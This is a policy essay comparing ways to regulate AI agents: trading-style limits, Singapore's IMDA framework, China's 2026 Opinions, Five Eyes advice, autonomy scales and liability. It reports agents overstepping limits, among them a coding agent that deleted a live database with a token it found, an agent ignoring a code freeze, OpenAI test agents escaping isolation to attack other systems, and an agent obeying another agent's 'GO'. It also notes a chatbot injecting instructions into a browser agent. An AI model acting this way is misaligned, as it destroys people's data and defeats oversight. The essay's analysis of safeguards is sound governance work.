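Limits are the easiest to copy when the damage grows with the number or size of actions, as it did at Knight. A daily spending cap would suit the invoice agent. At the online shop, a limit on which tables the script could delete from would have protected the gift-card balances. A cap on the number of deletions would not have helped, because the script deleted about as many accounts as the engineer expected. At PocketOS a single command did the damage, so the limit needed to be on the agent's permissions.

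Companies can also log which agent took each action and who was responsible for it, as trading firms must, but only if each agent has its own credentials. If an agent uses an employee's permissions, as Amazon's AI tools reportedly did, the log might show only the employee's name.

A stop function, which the AI Act also requires for high-risk systems, is most useful when the harm takes time. OpenAI's test agents attacked other companies' systems for days, so a prompt alert and a reliable way to halt them could have prevented much of the damage. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so even an alert within five seconds, the EU's standard for trading, would have left only about four seconds to react.

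Other trading duties need something like an exchange. Brokers can check customers' orders independently because customers can reach the market only through them. Exchanges can cancel completed trades because both sides have accepted their rules, and a market-wide kill switch works only if all trading passes through one place. No single company or authority holds a comparable position over AI agents in general.

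Some companies have the power to act on part of what agents do. Banks and payment networks are the closest parallel to automated trading, because payments have amounts, the companies already need licences, and they can hold a suspicious payment before it goes through. Cloud hosts can delay deletions, as Railway now does, whichever agent sends the command. Companies that supply models can see their customers' tool calls, but they often cannot tell whether an action is reversible, and anyone can avoid them by running a downloadable model.

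A legislator who wanted to copy the trading rules could therefore start with payments and hosted databases. Much less of the rules would carry over to an agent like MJ Rathbun, which needed only a website to publish its attack.

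## Guidance written for agents in Singapore, China and the Five Eyes countries

In the first half of 2026, several governments published guidance for AI agents across industries. Singapore issued a framework in January. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published advice at the start of May, and China issued a policy document a week later. All three connect risk with what an agent can access and do, and none sets a penalty.

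### How Singapore judges an agent

Singapore's technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published the most detailed of these documents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The country's digital ministry, MDDI, says in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that the framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Following it is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

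IMDA distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the actions its tools and permissions allow. An agent that can deploy code but needs approval for every step has a large action-space and little autonomy.

A company should then consider how much harm an error would do and how likely one is. The table applies IMDA's factors to an agent that reads emailed invoices from suppliers, matches them to orders and pays them from the company's bank account.

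| Factor | What it affects | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Area of use | Harm | Payments leave little room for error |
| Access to sensitive data | Harm | It sees suppliers' bank details and prices |
| Access to outside systems | Harm and likelihood | It connects to a bank and reads emails from strangers |
| Scope of actions | Harm | It can send money as well as read records |
| Reversibility | Harm | The company may never recover a mistaken payment |
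| Autonomy | Likelihood | Low if it follows a fixed procedure, higher if it settles disputed invoices itself |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | Low for matching invoices to orders, higher for disputes |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | Higher if the company bought the agent and cannot see how it works |
| Complexity of the system | Likelihood | Low for a single agent, higher if several pass work to each other |

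The area of use is only one of nine factors. The invoice agent does badly on every factor that affects harm, even though it falls outside the EU's high-risk list.

IMDA does not weight the factors or set a threshold, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same agent. In one of its case studies, Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include live deployments and security changes.

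Engineers at Dayos therefore approve or handle 40% of requests, whereas only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample looked irreversible. The figures differ partly because one request can involve many tool calls, and partly because Dayos also requires approval for partly reversible actions. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, which is questionable because the wrong person may copy the data before an engineer withdraws access.

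### Singapore's measures, applied to the invoice agent

IMDA's first recommendation is to limit what the agent can do. The agent should have only the tools and data its task requires, and software should enforce the limits wherever possible, because a model may not follow instructions in a prompt. The invoice agent could have permission to read the list of suppliers' bank accounts but not change it, and the payment system could refuse any transfer that goes to an account not on the list or would exceed a daily cap.

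The agent should also have its own identity, linked to a person or department responsible for it. IMDA adds that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This limit is fairly weak when the user has too much authority, as the engineer using Kiro at Amazon did.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has gone furthest among IMDA's case studies in limiting an agent that moves money. Before each monthly payroll, its human resources director issues the payroll agent a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling for the bank transfer, set at total base salary plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent works with reference numbers and never receives salaries or bank details.

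Payroll suits this method because the company knows roughly what it will pay. Invoices vary much more from month to month, so the ceiling would have to be high enough for a busy month. A false invoice for a modest sum could then fit under it. The list of approved bank accounts would stop some of those payments, but not a second payment of a genuine invoice.

IMDA also advises companies to assign responsibilities before they deploy an agent. Senior managers decide which uses to permit, product teams build and test the agent, security staff look for weaknesses, and users report faults. Contracts with outside suppliers should cover matters such as security and performance. The company should ask for features such as narrow access tokens and logs of tool calls. If the supplier lacks them, the company should choose another supplier or give the agent less to do. PocketOS's founder might have learned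 of the risk by asking Railway about the scope of its tokens.

The next measure is to set checkpoints where a person must approve the action. IMDA suggests them for high-stakes actions, unusual behaviour, and irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Elsewhere, the framework's example of a critical step is a payment above a set amount. Suppose the agent pays 400 invoices a month, of which 20 are unusually large or go to a supplier's new bank account. Approving every payment would mean 400 requests, nearly all routine, while approving only the unusual ones would mean 20.

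IMDA accepts that reviewers get tired and come to trust the agent too much. It advises companies to keep requests short, state the risk clearly, and track how often reviewers refuse and how fast they respond. Sending reviewers an occasional fake invoice would test them better than tracking either measure.

IMDA suggests that the system refuse the action if no supervisor is available. This works well for invoices, since paying a supplier a day late does little harm. Refusing would be a mistake for the security agent that detects an intruder at three in the morning, unless the company has already allowed it to disconnect a server without approval.

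Before deployment, companies should test whether the agent completes whole tasks, follows company policy, asks for approval when it should, and calls the right tools with the right inputs. IMDA recommends running the tests in an environment as close as possible to the live one and repeating them, because an agent may act differently on the same input. The invoice agent's owner could run it on last year's invoices after adding duplicates, altered account numbers and hidden instructions to pay someone else.

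Hidden instructions are a realistic danger. Google and several Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a web browser. They had a malicious chatbot tell an agent to visit other web addresses, and in some runs the agent did.

After deployment, the company should expand the agent's work gradually, perhaps starting with small invoices from a few long-standing suppliers. It should log what the agent does, halt it after serious alerts, and review it again after major changes such as a new model. IMDA lets the company decide how thorough that review should be, whereas under the EU AI Act a high-risk agent might need a new formal assessment after such a change.

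### China's Implementation Opinions

China's document, the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*, is dated 8 May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), three agencies issued it: the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planner) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

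The Opinions are policy rather than law. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes them as "high-level opinions" that prepare the way for a framework. The full text, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, contains no penalties or starting date. Much of it tells officials to study, develop or explore something, so any firm duties for companies will probably come from later rules.

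The text divides decisions into those that only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. Agents must not exceed what the user has authorised. Even when an agent decides by itself, the user keeps the right to know about the decision and has the final say.

The Opinions do not assign particular actions to these groups. Geopolitechs points out that it is still unclear whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files or email customers without asking. The user's final say is also of little use for an action like the deletion at PocketOS, unless the user can approve it beforehand or undo it afterwards.

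The Opinions set out tiers based on the setting in which an agent works and its potential impact. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the internet regulator and the sector's regulator will decide which uses to permit and apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields, such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies' own assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, though they support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

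A company's invoice agent and the shop's coding assistant would most naturally count as office work. Regulators could still treat them more strictly because of their potential impact, but the text doesn't require this. China's tiers could therefore leave much the same gap as the EU's list.

In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official attributed privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control to agents' "high autonomy" and extensive permissions. It is a little surprising, then, that neither characteristic determines an agent's tier.

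Recalls are a useful idea that Singapore's framework lacks. If a coding agent deleted the wrong data, a recall could deal with every customer's copy at once, whereas a deployer can fix only its own. Officials will also explore platforms that register agents and their developers, which might help when nobody knows who is behind an agent, as with MJ Rathbun. But an operator who wants to stay anonymous is unlikely to register voluntarily.

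The same agencies want companies to use far more agents. The Opinions promote their use in 19 areas, from software engineering to court work, and the government aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. Geopolitechs summarises the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way" and reports that many Chinese experts consider catastrophic scenarios overstated, because people can always restrict an agent's computing power, credit and access. Two months after the Opinions came out, OpenAI's test agents escaped such restrictions through flaws in the company's systems.

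### The Five Eyes advice

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) covers the risks of agents under five headings: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, issued the guidance with its partners in the other four Five Eyes countries. The NSA (2026), the US electronic intelligence agency, emphasises the use of agents in critical infrastructure and defence. But the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also addresses ordinary industry, including organisations that design, develop or use agents.

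The agencies are stricter than Singapore about agents' privileges. Biometric Update reports that they advise against giving an agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and say organisations should ideally use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes their reasoning, which is that until security practices and standards mature, organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

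The agencies recommend human approval for high-impact actions wherever "the cost of error is high", Cybersecurity Dive reports. Their examples are system resets, deleting critical records and "network egress", or sending data out of an organisation's network. Resets and deletions of critical records are rare enough for a person to review, but an agent that searches the web or sends email sends data out constantly, so companies would have to decide which outgoing data needs approval.

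On a strict reading, this advice rules out letting the invoice agent send any payments for now. The agent could prepare payments for an employee to send. Under Singapore's framework, the agent could pay routine invoices itself if its limits and checkpoints were good enough.

Choosing a low-risk task is not enough, however, since PocketOS's agent was doing a routine job when it deleted the live data. The advice on privileges would have helped more, provided the company applied it to every credential the agent could find, including any it had not been given.

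### Comparing the three

| | Singapore | China | Five Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What calls for more control | Nine factors, including access, reversibility and autonomy | The setting and potential impact | Broad access and costly errors |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Government policy, with details to follow | Advice |
| Who should act | Organisations that deploy agents | Regulators first, then developers, platforms and users | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents |
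| If someone ignores it | No penalty, but existing law still applies | No penalty in the text, though it plans recalls in sensitive sectors | No penalty |
| The invoice agent | May pay, with limits and checkpoints | Probably in the lower-risk tier | Should probably not pay by itself yet |

Singapore's approach best fits the argument for extra scrutiny because it takes account of autonomy and reversibility in any sector and applies the strictest controls to particular actions. China's is the most likely to become binding, but its stricter tier depends mainly on the sector. The Five Eyes agencies also take reversibility seriously, but they deal with much of the risk by advising organisations not to give agents important work.

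The Chinese text also provides for one sanction outside the courts. Industry bodies may rate the companies that make and distribute agents, and take "lawful disciplinary actions" over abuses such as concealing defects. Joining the ratings would be voluntary, so the worst companies could presumably stay out.

### What voluntary guidance can do

Agencies can change guidance quickly, and much more easily than the EU can change its list of high-risk uses. IMDA revised its framework within four months and added two of the nine factors, the complexity of the system and reliance on outside providers. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on minimal permissions and human approval, and recommended starting with lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied its guidance to a new incident and extended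 the advice to individuals.

It can also be more precise than a risk class with little effort. Dayos lets its agent reset passwords freely but keeps it away from live deployments, and it could set these limits without a regulator deciding whether the whole agent was high-risk. A legislator could hardly write a law that sorted every company's IT requests this way.

There is little evidence that companies follow such guidance. Most of it comes from Singapore, where the revised framework contains 14 case studies from companies and public bodies, including Tencent, Workday and the bank OCBC. These show that organisations can apply the measures, at least if they have technical staff. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency and requires a more demanding review for those at the highest levels.

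But these organisations volunteered and describe their own practices, and IMDA gives no figure for how many others follow the framework. Some of the practices are also older than the framework. Singapore's government technology agency began cautiously introducing coding agents in October 2025, three months before the framework's launch.

One of the case studies departs from IMDA's main advice, which is to give each agent only as much access as its task requires. Stability Solutions, a company that builds systems for verifying data, runs 26 agents around the clock and designed its internal system to have as much information as possible. IMDA includes the company because of the extra controls on an agent that talks to outsiders. Nobody had to explain the departure from its advice.

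A more basic weakness is that each company decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. This is fairly reasonable for the invoice agent, because the company loses its own money if the agent pays the wrong account. But the online shop's customers would bear most of the loss, so the shop could follow the framework in good faith and still conclude that the risk is tolerable.

MJ Rathbun's operator behaved much as this would predict, and was careful with their own data but not with other people's reputations. IMDA later advised against leaving OpenClaw, the software behind that agent, unsupervised for long periods. Good advice like this is least likely to influence someone who is anonymous and has little to lose.

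Legal force would not be enough by itself either, as Knight Capital's failure showed. But some of IMDA's measures are specific enough to become legal duties, such as a separate identity for each agent, software limits on its access, and logs that nobody can delete. An inspector could check whether a company had these, though it would be much harder to check whether the company had been right to accept the remaining risk.

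## Proposals to regulate by level of autonomy

Under voluntary guidance, the company running an agent decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. Some researchers would limit that freedom by grading agents on their autonomy and setting stricter conditions for higher grades. Their scales measure different things, so the same agent can rank near the top of one and lower on another.

### Five levels and a certificate

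In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designs it to operate without the user's involvement. Each of their five levels corresponds to a role for the user. The table applies the levels to the online shop's coding assistant.

| Level | User's role | What the engineer does while the accounts are merged |
|---|---|---|
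| 1 | Operator | Plans the merge and asks the assistant for help with particular steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the assistant's plan and answers its questions |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies a missing password or signs off on a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can only switch the assistant off |

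An agent's tools do not affect its level of autonomy. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching is highly autonomous.

Feng and colleagues suggest using the levels in an autonomy certificate, a digital document that caps the level at which an agent may run. The issuer would be a third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute, METR or a private company. The procedure has three steps:

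1. The developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which sets out evidence that the agent stays at or below a stated level.
2. The issuer runs its own private tests of that claim.
3. If the agent passes, the issuer grants the certificate, which other developers and agents can read. If it fails, the developer revises the agent or the case and applies again.

A certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. Changing any of these can void the certificate by altering how the agent interacts with its user. For example, a new tool that can modify a database creates situations in which the agent should ask for approval. The developer must then renew the certificate through the same procedure, though a minor change could get a quicker review.

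The PocketOS case shows a weakness in this plan. The company's agent gained control of its hosting account with a token it found in an unrelated file. Nobody had changed the model or added a tool, so nothing would have prompted a certificate renewal.

*Soei* (2026) proposes basing an agent's level of autonomy on its results. A coding agent would earn a level for one class of task by meeting measured targets, and would lose it automatically if its results got worse, for instance after a model upgrade. This should catch gradual decline better than a certificate does, but demoting an agent after it has deleted a live database comes too late to prevent the loss.

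Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The tester chooses a success rate, runs the agent alone, then adds increasing help from a user until the agent reaches that rate. The amount of help the agent needed determines its autonomy level.

Suppose an agent completes 85% of its tasks alone and 93% when a user approves steps and supplies passwords. The agent is at level 5 if the required success rate is 80% but at level 4 if it is 90%, so a stricter standard makes the same agent look less autonomous. An agent that runs unattended and often fails would also miss level 5, although it may need supervision more than any other. The test mostly measures how much help an agent needs to do well, but a regulator would want to know how much supervision it actually gets.

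### Profiles and permissions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents from 0 to 5 on four scales: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They adapted the autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity rises as an agent handles more subgoals and harder trade-offs between them, and generality rises with the range of tasks it can do.

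A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but 2 for generality. The 2024 language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools, scores 4 for goal complexity and 3 for the other three properties. Each score is meant to inform a different kind of oversight. High autonomy calls for continuous monitoring, for example, while complex goals call for better ways of checking whether the agent is pursuing what its user wanted.

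Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale fits databases poorly. They distinguish simulated environments, environments that an agent can affect only through people, and physical environments, but a live database is none of these. They associate irreversible consequences with physical environments, though deleting a database can be just as irreversible. They describe the scale as a first attempt and mention reversibility as a possible addition.

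*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that the oil company ExxonMobil developed for its own agents. Reviewers first rate what an agent is technically able to do, from C1 to C5. This rating sets the highest level of autonomy they may allow it, from A1 to A5. They then lower the allowed level until the risk is acceptable, taking reversibility into account. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the agent.

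The important boundary is between autonomy levels A3 and A4. At A3, an agent may act only if a person approves the action, someone can reverse it, or another safeguard is in place. At A4, it may take irreversible actions without approval for each one.

One of the company's agents finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Reviewers rated it C4 but allowed it only A3, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. Another agent advises engineers on oil-well equipment. It could act at A3, but reviewers keep it at A2, where it only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice once the equipment is down the well.

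This scheme deals with irreversibility more directly than Feng and colleagues' levels do. But ExxonMobil is assessing its own agents, and the published evidence consists of two examples. The reviewers also treat the data repairs as reversible while warning that a bad repair could damage data "silently", in which case the company might not notice the damage and so could not reverse it.

### The case against full autonomy

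The strictest position comes from four researchers at Hugging Face. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. Such agents are at the top of a five-level scale based on how much of a program the model controls. At the first level, the model only produces text. At the second, it controls which branch of the program runs, at the third, which tool to call, and at the fourth, which steps to take and when to stop.

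Mitchell and colleagues examined how the benefits and risks for 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, change as autonomy rises. Some benefits grow, since an agent that needs less guidance can be more useful, but so do risks to safety, security and privacy. Up to the fourth level, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create security breaches that its developers never foresaw. The researchers conclude that partly autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefits and risks, and they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy.

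They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example is good evidence for keeping people involved when they have an independent source of information, but weaker evidence for an approval gate where the reviewer sees only the agent's own request.

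The July 2026 break-in fits their warning well, because OpenAI's agents got around the limits that people had set. But OpenAI had intended them to stay isolated, and a rule against developing agents that act beyond their constraints would not have helped it recognize beforehand that it had built one.

This difficulty comes from how the scale defines full autonomy. Coding agents routinely write and run code, so the scale's wording would make most of them fully autonomous, including the shop's assistant. But if a sandbox or a limit on permissions counts as a predefined constraint, hardly any commercial agent is fully autonomous. A ban would therefore cover either most coding agents or almost no commercial agents, depending on how a court read the definition.

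Feng and colleagues think the risks of full autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they see two possible exceptions. One is when the information is so complex that a user cannot follow it and may introduce errors by intervening. The other is when an agent runs in a sealed environment and cannot harm anyone outside it. This second exception applies only if the environment stays sealed, and in a case at OpenAI it did not.

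Some people also want full autonomy because they expect it to be part of artificial general intelligence, which they hope will help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too.

Other opponents of full autonomy define it instead as AI that sets or changes its own objectives. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that an agent might need this ability to resolve a choice between competing values. The paper does not conclude that developers should allow this ability, because people may want to make some of those choices themselves.

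### Two agents on four scales

Suppose the online shop runs two agents. The email agent replies to customers' questions without approval. Staff can read its log and switch it off, and it can't issue refunds or change records. The database agent merges duplicate accounts by writing scripts, and an engineer must approve each script before it runs on live data.

The researchers did not rate these agents, so the placements in the table are judgements.

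| Scheme | Email agent | Database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 5 (user as observer) | Level 4 (user as approver) |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy 4, efficacy 2, goal complexity 2, generality 2 | Autonomy 3, efficacy 3 or 4, goal complexity 3, generality 2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability C3, so at most A3, which requires a safeguard before it sends anything irreversible | Capability C4, allowed A3 with the engineer's approval |
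| Mitchell and colleagues | Fourth of five levels, because it chooses among fixed tools | Fifth level, because it writes and runs code |

A law that reserved its strictest duties for the top level would apply them only to the email agent on Feng and colleagues' scale, and only to the database agent on Mitchell and colleagues' scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles do not produce a ranking, so a legislator would have to decide whether autonomy or efficacy matters more. Under ExxonMobil's scheme, the database agent could stay as it is, but the email agent would have to change, perhaps by holding each message for ten minutes so that staff could cancel it.

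Most people would probably worry more about the database agent, because a bad email usually upsets one customer, while a bad script can wipe out thousands of gift-card balances. Feng and colleagues' scale rates the database agent lower because the engineer must approve its scripts, but that approval offers little protection if the engineer approves nearly everything.

### Autonomy as a legal trigger

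Autonomy already triggers legal duties in a few fields, including algorithmic trading in the EU. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) describes how UK law shifts responsibility from the person in the car to the developer once the vehicle drives itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) compares part of the approval process for such vehicles to a driving test. This works for cars because driving is one activity with familiar standards, and the law can depend on whether the car is driving itself at a given moment.

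The autonomy of a general agent is often adjustable. Staufer and colleagues applied Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels to 30 agents and found that most covered a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to level 4. Breeze, HubSpot's tool for building business agents, was at levels 1 to 3 while a customer designed an agent, but the finished agent could run at level 5. Approval was on by default, but the customer could turn it off.

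The provider therefore can't know the level at the time of sale. A law could classify each product by the highest level it allows, but this would put many cautious users under the strictest rules. It could instead classify each customer's settings, but the duties might then change whenever someone changed a setting. A single agent can also have several levels at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing the level separately for each class of task, by balancing the expected harm against the cost of review.

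There is also no agreed measure of autonomy. Three of the proposed scales have a level called A3 or A.3, but they define it differently. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, an agent at this level still needs a person's input for critical decisions. In Zheng and colleagues' scale, it may act with approval, reversibility or another safeguard. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), it takes consequential actions by itself within set limits. Some agreement may be emerging, since *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also adopts Feng and colleagues' levels. A legislator could also pick a scale, but that scale would still need a reliable test.

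Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind The Gap*, reject levels of autonomy altogether. They argue that a model becomes an agent when software puts it in a loop and lets it call tools, which is a difference in kind rather than degree. They say regulators should examine permissions, sandboxes and the surrounding code. That is good advice about what to inspect, but they overstate the case against degrees. They describe autonomy as the absence of human confirmation between the model's output and the action, and that does come in degrees, because a developer can require confirmation for all, some or none of an agent's actions.

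They also warn that providers could avoid strict duties by keeping their agents just below the threshold. If those duties began at level 5, a provider could add an "Approve" button and call the agent level 4. Reviewers who performed like Anthropic's testers would still let through about 86% of plainly dangerous commands.

Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals as an unsolved problem at level 4. Their definition of a user makes the problem worse because it includes other AI agents. During the attack on Hugging Face, an agent treated another agent's "GO" as authorisation. A law could close this loophole by counting an approval only if a person gives it and reviewers catch a set share of bad requests planted by testers.

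Finally, a highly autonomous agent may be nearly harmless. An agent that reads the shop's sales figures all night and writes a summary for the manager could be at level 5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give an agent that can only observe a 0 for efficacy. This one would probably get a 2, the same as ChatGPT-3.5, because it can affect the shop only through what the manager does with the summary. It might still mislead the manager, or leak confidential figures if it could reach the internet. It can't delete or spend anything, yet an autonomy trigger would put it under stricter rules than the database agent.

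### Adding irreversibility and reach

An agent's intended purpose may be no better than its autonomy as a trigger for regulation. In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, a University of Pavia policy brief, Faroldi (2026) argues that the EU AI Act assesses risk as if every AI system were an ordinary product. That approach requires a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity can be estimated. Faroldi argues that a general agent, unlike a coffee machine, meets none of these conditions, because it does whatever its user needs, combines actions in ways nobody anticipated, and changes the situation in which harm might occur.

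Faroldi considers this a conceptual failure that more testing cannot fix. For agents in a closed setting, though, he proposes a measure that does not depend on purpose. An assessor sets constraints, such as a ban on deception, and adds up the possible violations, each weighted by its probability. For general agents, he thinks physical limits and risk assessment are not enough, and recommends designing agents that treat legal norms as reasons for action. This would be difficult with current technology, given that Replit's agent ignored an explicit code freeze.

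The argument about purpose is convincing, but it may be too early to conclude that general agents can't be assessed. An assessor couldn't list every script a shop's AI assistant might write, but could start from what its permissions allow and list outcomes to prevent, such as deleting live customer records.

A trigger could combine autonomy with irreversibility and reach, meaning how many people, records or systems an agent's actions can affect. The three should be multiplied rather than added, because an agent that can't cause lasting damage should score zero however autonomous it is. Lasting loss can be estimated by multiplying the number of errors by the share that nobody catches beforehand, the share of those that nobody can undo, and the average loss from each.

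Suppose each agent makes ten harmful errors a year. All the figures in the table are invented except the 86.4%, which is based on the assumption that the engineer is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers.

| Agent | Errors not caught | Errors nobody can undo | Loss per error | Lasting loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email agent, no approval | 100% | 100% | €50 | €500 |
| Database agent, no approval | 100% | 50% | €20,000 | €100,000 |
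| Database agent, with approval | 86.4% | 50% | €20,000 | €86,400 |
| Database agent, with approval and better backups | 86.4% | 5% | €20,000 | €8,640 |

Requiring the engineer's approval moves the database agent down one level on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale but prevents less than a seventh of the loss. Better backups prevent nine-tenths of the remaining loss without changing the agent's level. Autonomy matters much more when people review well. If the engineer caught 80% of errors, approval alone would reduce the loss to €20,000.

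A sensible rule might therefore use irreversibility and reach to decide which agents it covers, then relax some duties for agents whose reviewers demonstrably catch errors. Adding an "Approve" button would not exempt an agent. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) supports separating irreversibility and reach from autonomy. It adapts Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy, adds a second scale for an agent's operational reach, and treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. Singapore's framework also considers all three factors but leaves companies to weigh them.

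Reversibility and reach are easier to check than autonomy. An inspector can delete a test record and see whether the company can restore it, and can ask for a list of every system the agent's credentials give it access to. The deployer would have to do much of this checking, because a provider such as Cursor can't know what access tokens its customers have left in their files. The rule would still need a threshold for serious loss, and if that threshold were too low, the rule would again create the burden of regulating mostly harmless agents.

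Publishing fits this approach less well than deletions and payments do. The agent MJ Rathbun had permission to post on its own blog and comment on GitHub. Those permissions would look modest on any list of credentials, but its attack on Shambaugh still harmed his reputation.

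## Liability for an agent's actions as an alternative

A legislator could instead impose no advance duties on agents outside the high-risk categories and make someone pay when one causes harm. This would cost providers of harmless agents almost nothing and give companies with dangerous agents a financial reason to make them safer.

*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* explains the logic of liability using the example of a railway that causes fires. A ban could close a railway that is worth far more than the property it burns. If the railway has to pay for the fires instead, it will probably pass some of the cost on to its customers and keep running. If the fires destroy more value than the railway creates, it will shut down, which is the right result.

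The effect of liability depends on which kind applies. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. As an example of strict liability, Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, describes a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay if the animal hurts anyone.

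The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. A victim would have to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

A contributor to the Institute for Law & AI's blog expects that inquiry to be narrow. After a road accident, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the driver should have chosen a lighter car. They would similarly ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but probably not whether it should have built such a system at all. A court hearing a negligence case about the online shop might therefore never consider whether the assistant had too much autonomy.

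Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that courts should apply an existing exception for ultrahazardous activities to advanced AI. Liability for these activities, such as blasting with explosives, is strict because care cannot remove the danger. Applying the exception is plausible for a model that can break into other companies' systems, but much less so for an agent that pays invoices.

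### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. For an agent that destroys a customer's data, some of these favor liability and others favor regulation.

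Liability mostly makes better use than regulation of what companies know about their agents. Providers can see how their agents fail, and deployers know which databases and passwords an agent can reach, while a regulator sees neither. But there may be no single company that knows enough, as neither PocketOS nor Cursor did before the deletion. Liability also depends on companies acting on what they could find out, and Knight Capital failed to do so even though it bore most of the loss itself.

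Lower administrative cost is another argument for liability, because nobody spends anything on a case until there is harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, 30 of them dangerous, classifying every agent as high-risk cost €30 million. If each dangerous agent led to one lawsuit with €100,000 in legal costs, the total would be €3 million. That is more than the €2.3 million cost of the narrower trigger, and in all 30 cases the harm would already have happened.

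A serious problem with liability is that providers may be unable to pay for the harm their agents cause. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of destroying data worth €20 million to a provider's customers. The expected loss is €200,000 a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for €50,000 is worth buying. But if the provider has only €1 million, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is €10,000 and it will skip the safeguard. Even if it were certain to be sued, the provider would need more than €5 million at stake for the safeguard to be worth buying.

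Lawsuits are far from certain, however. If the online shop's script wiped €40 from each of 3,000 customers, they would lose €120,000 in total, but hardly any of them would go to court over €40. Group actions help by letting customers claim together. A business customer with a large loss is much more likely to sue, unless its contract with the provider limits what it can recover.

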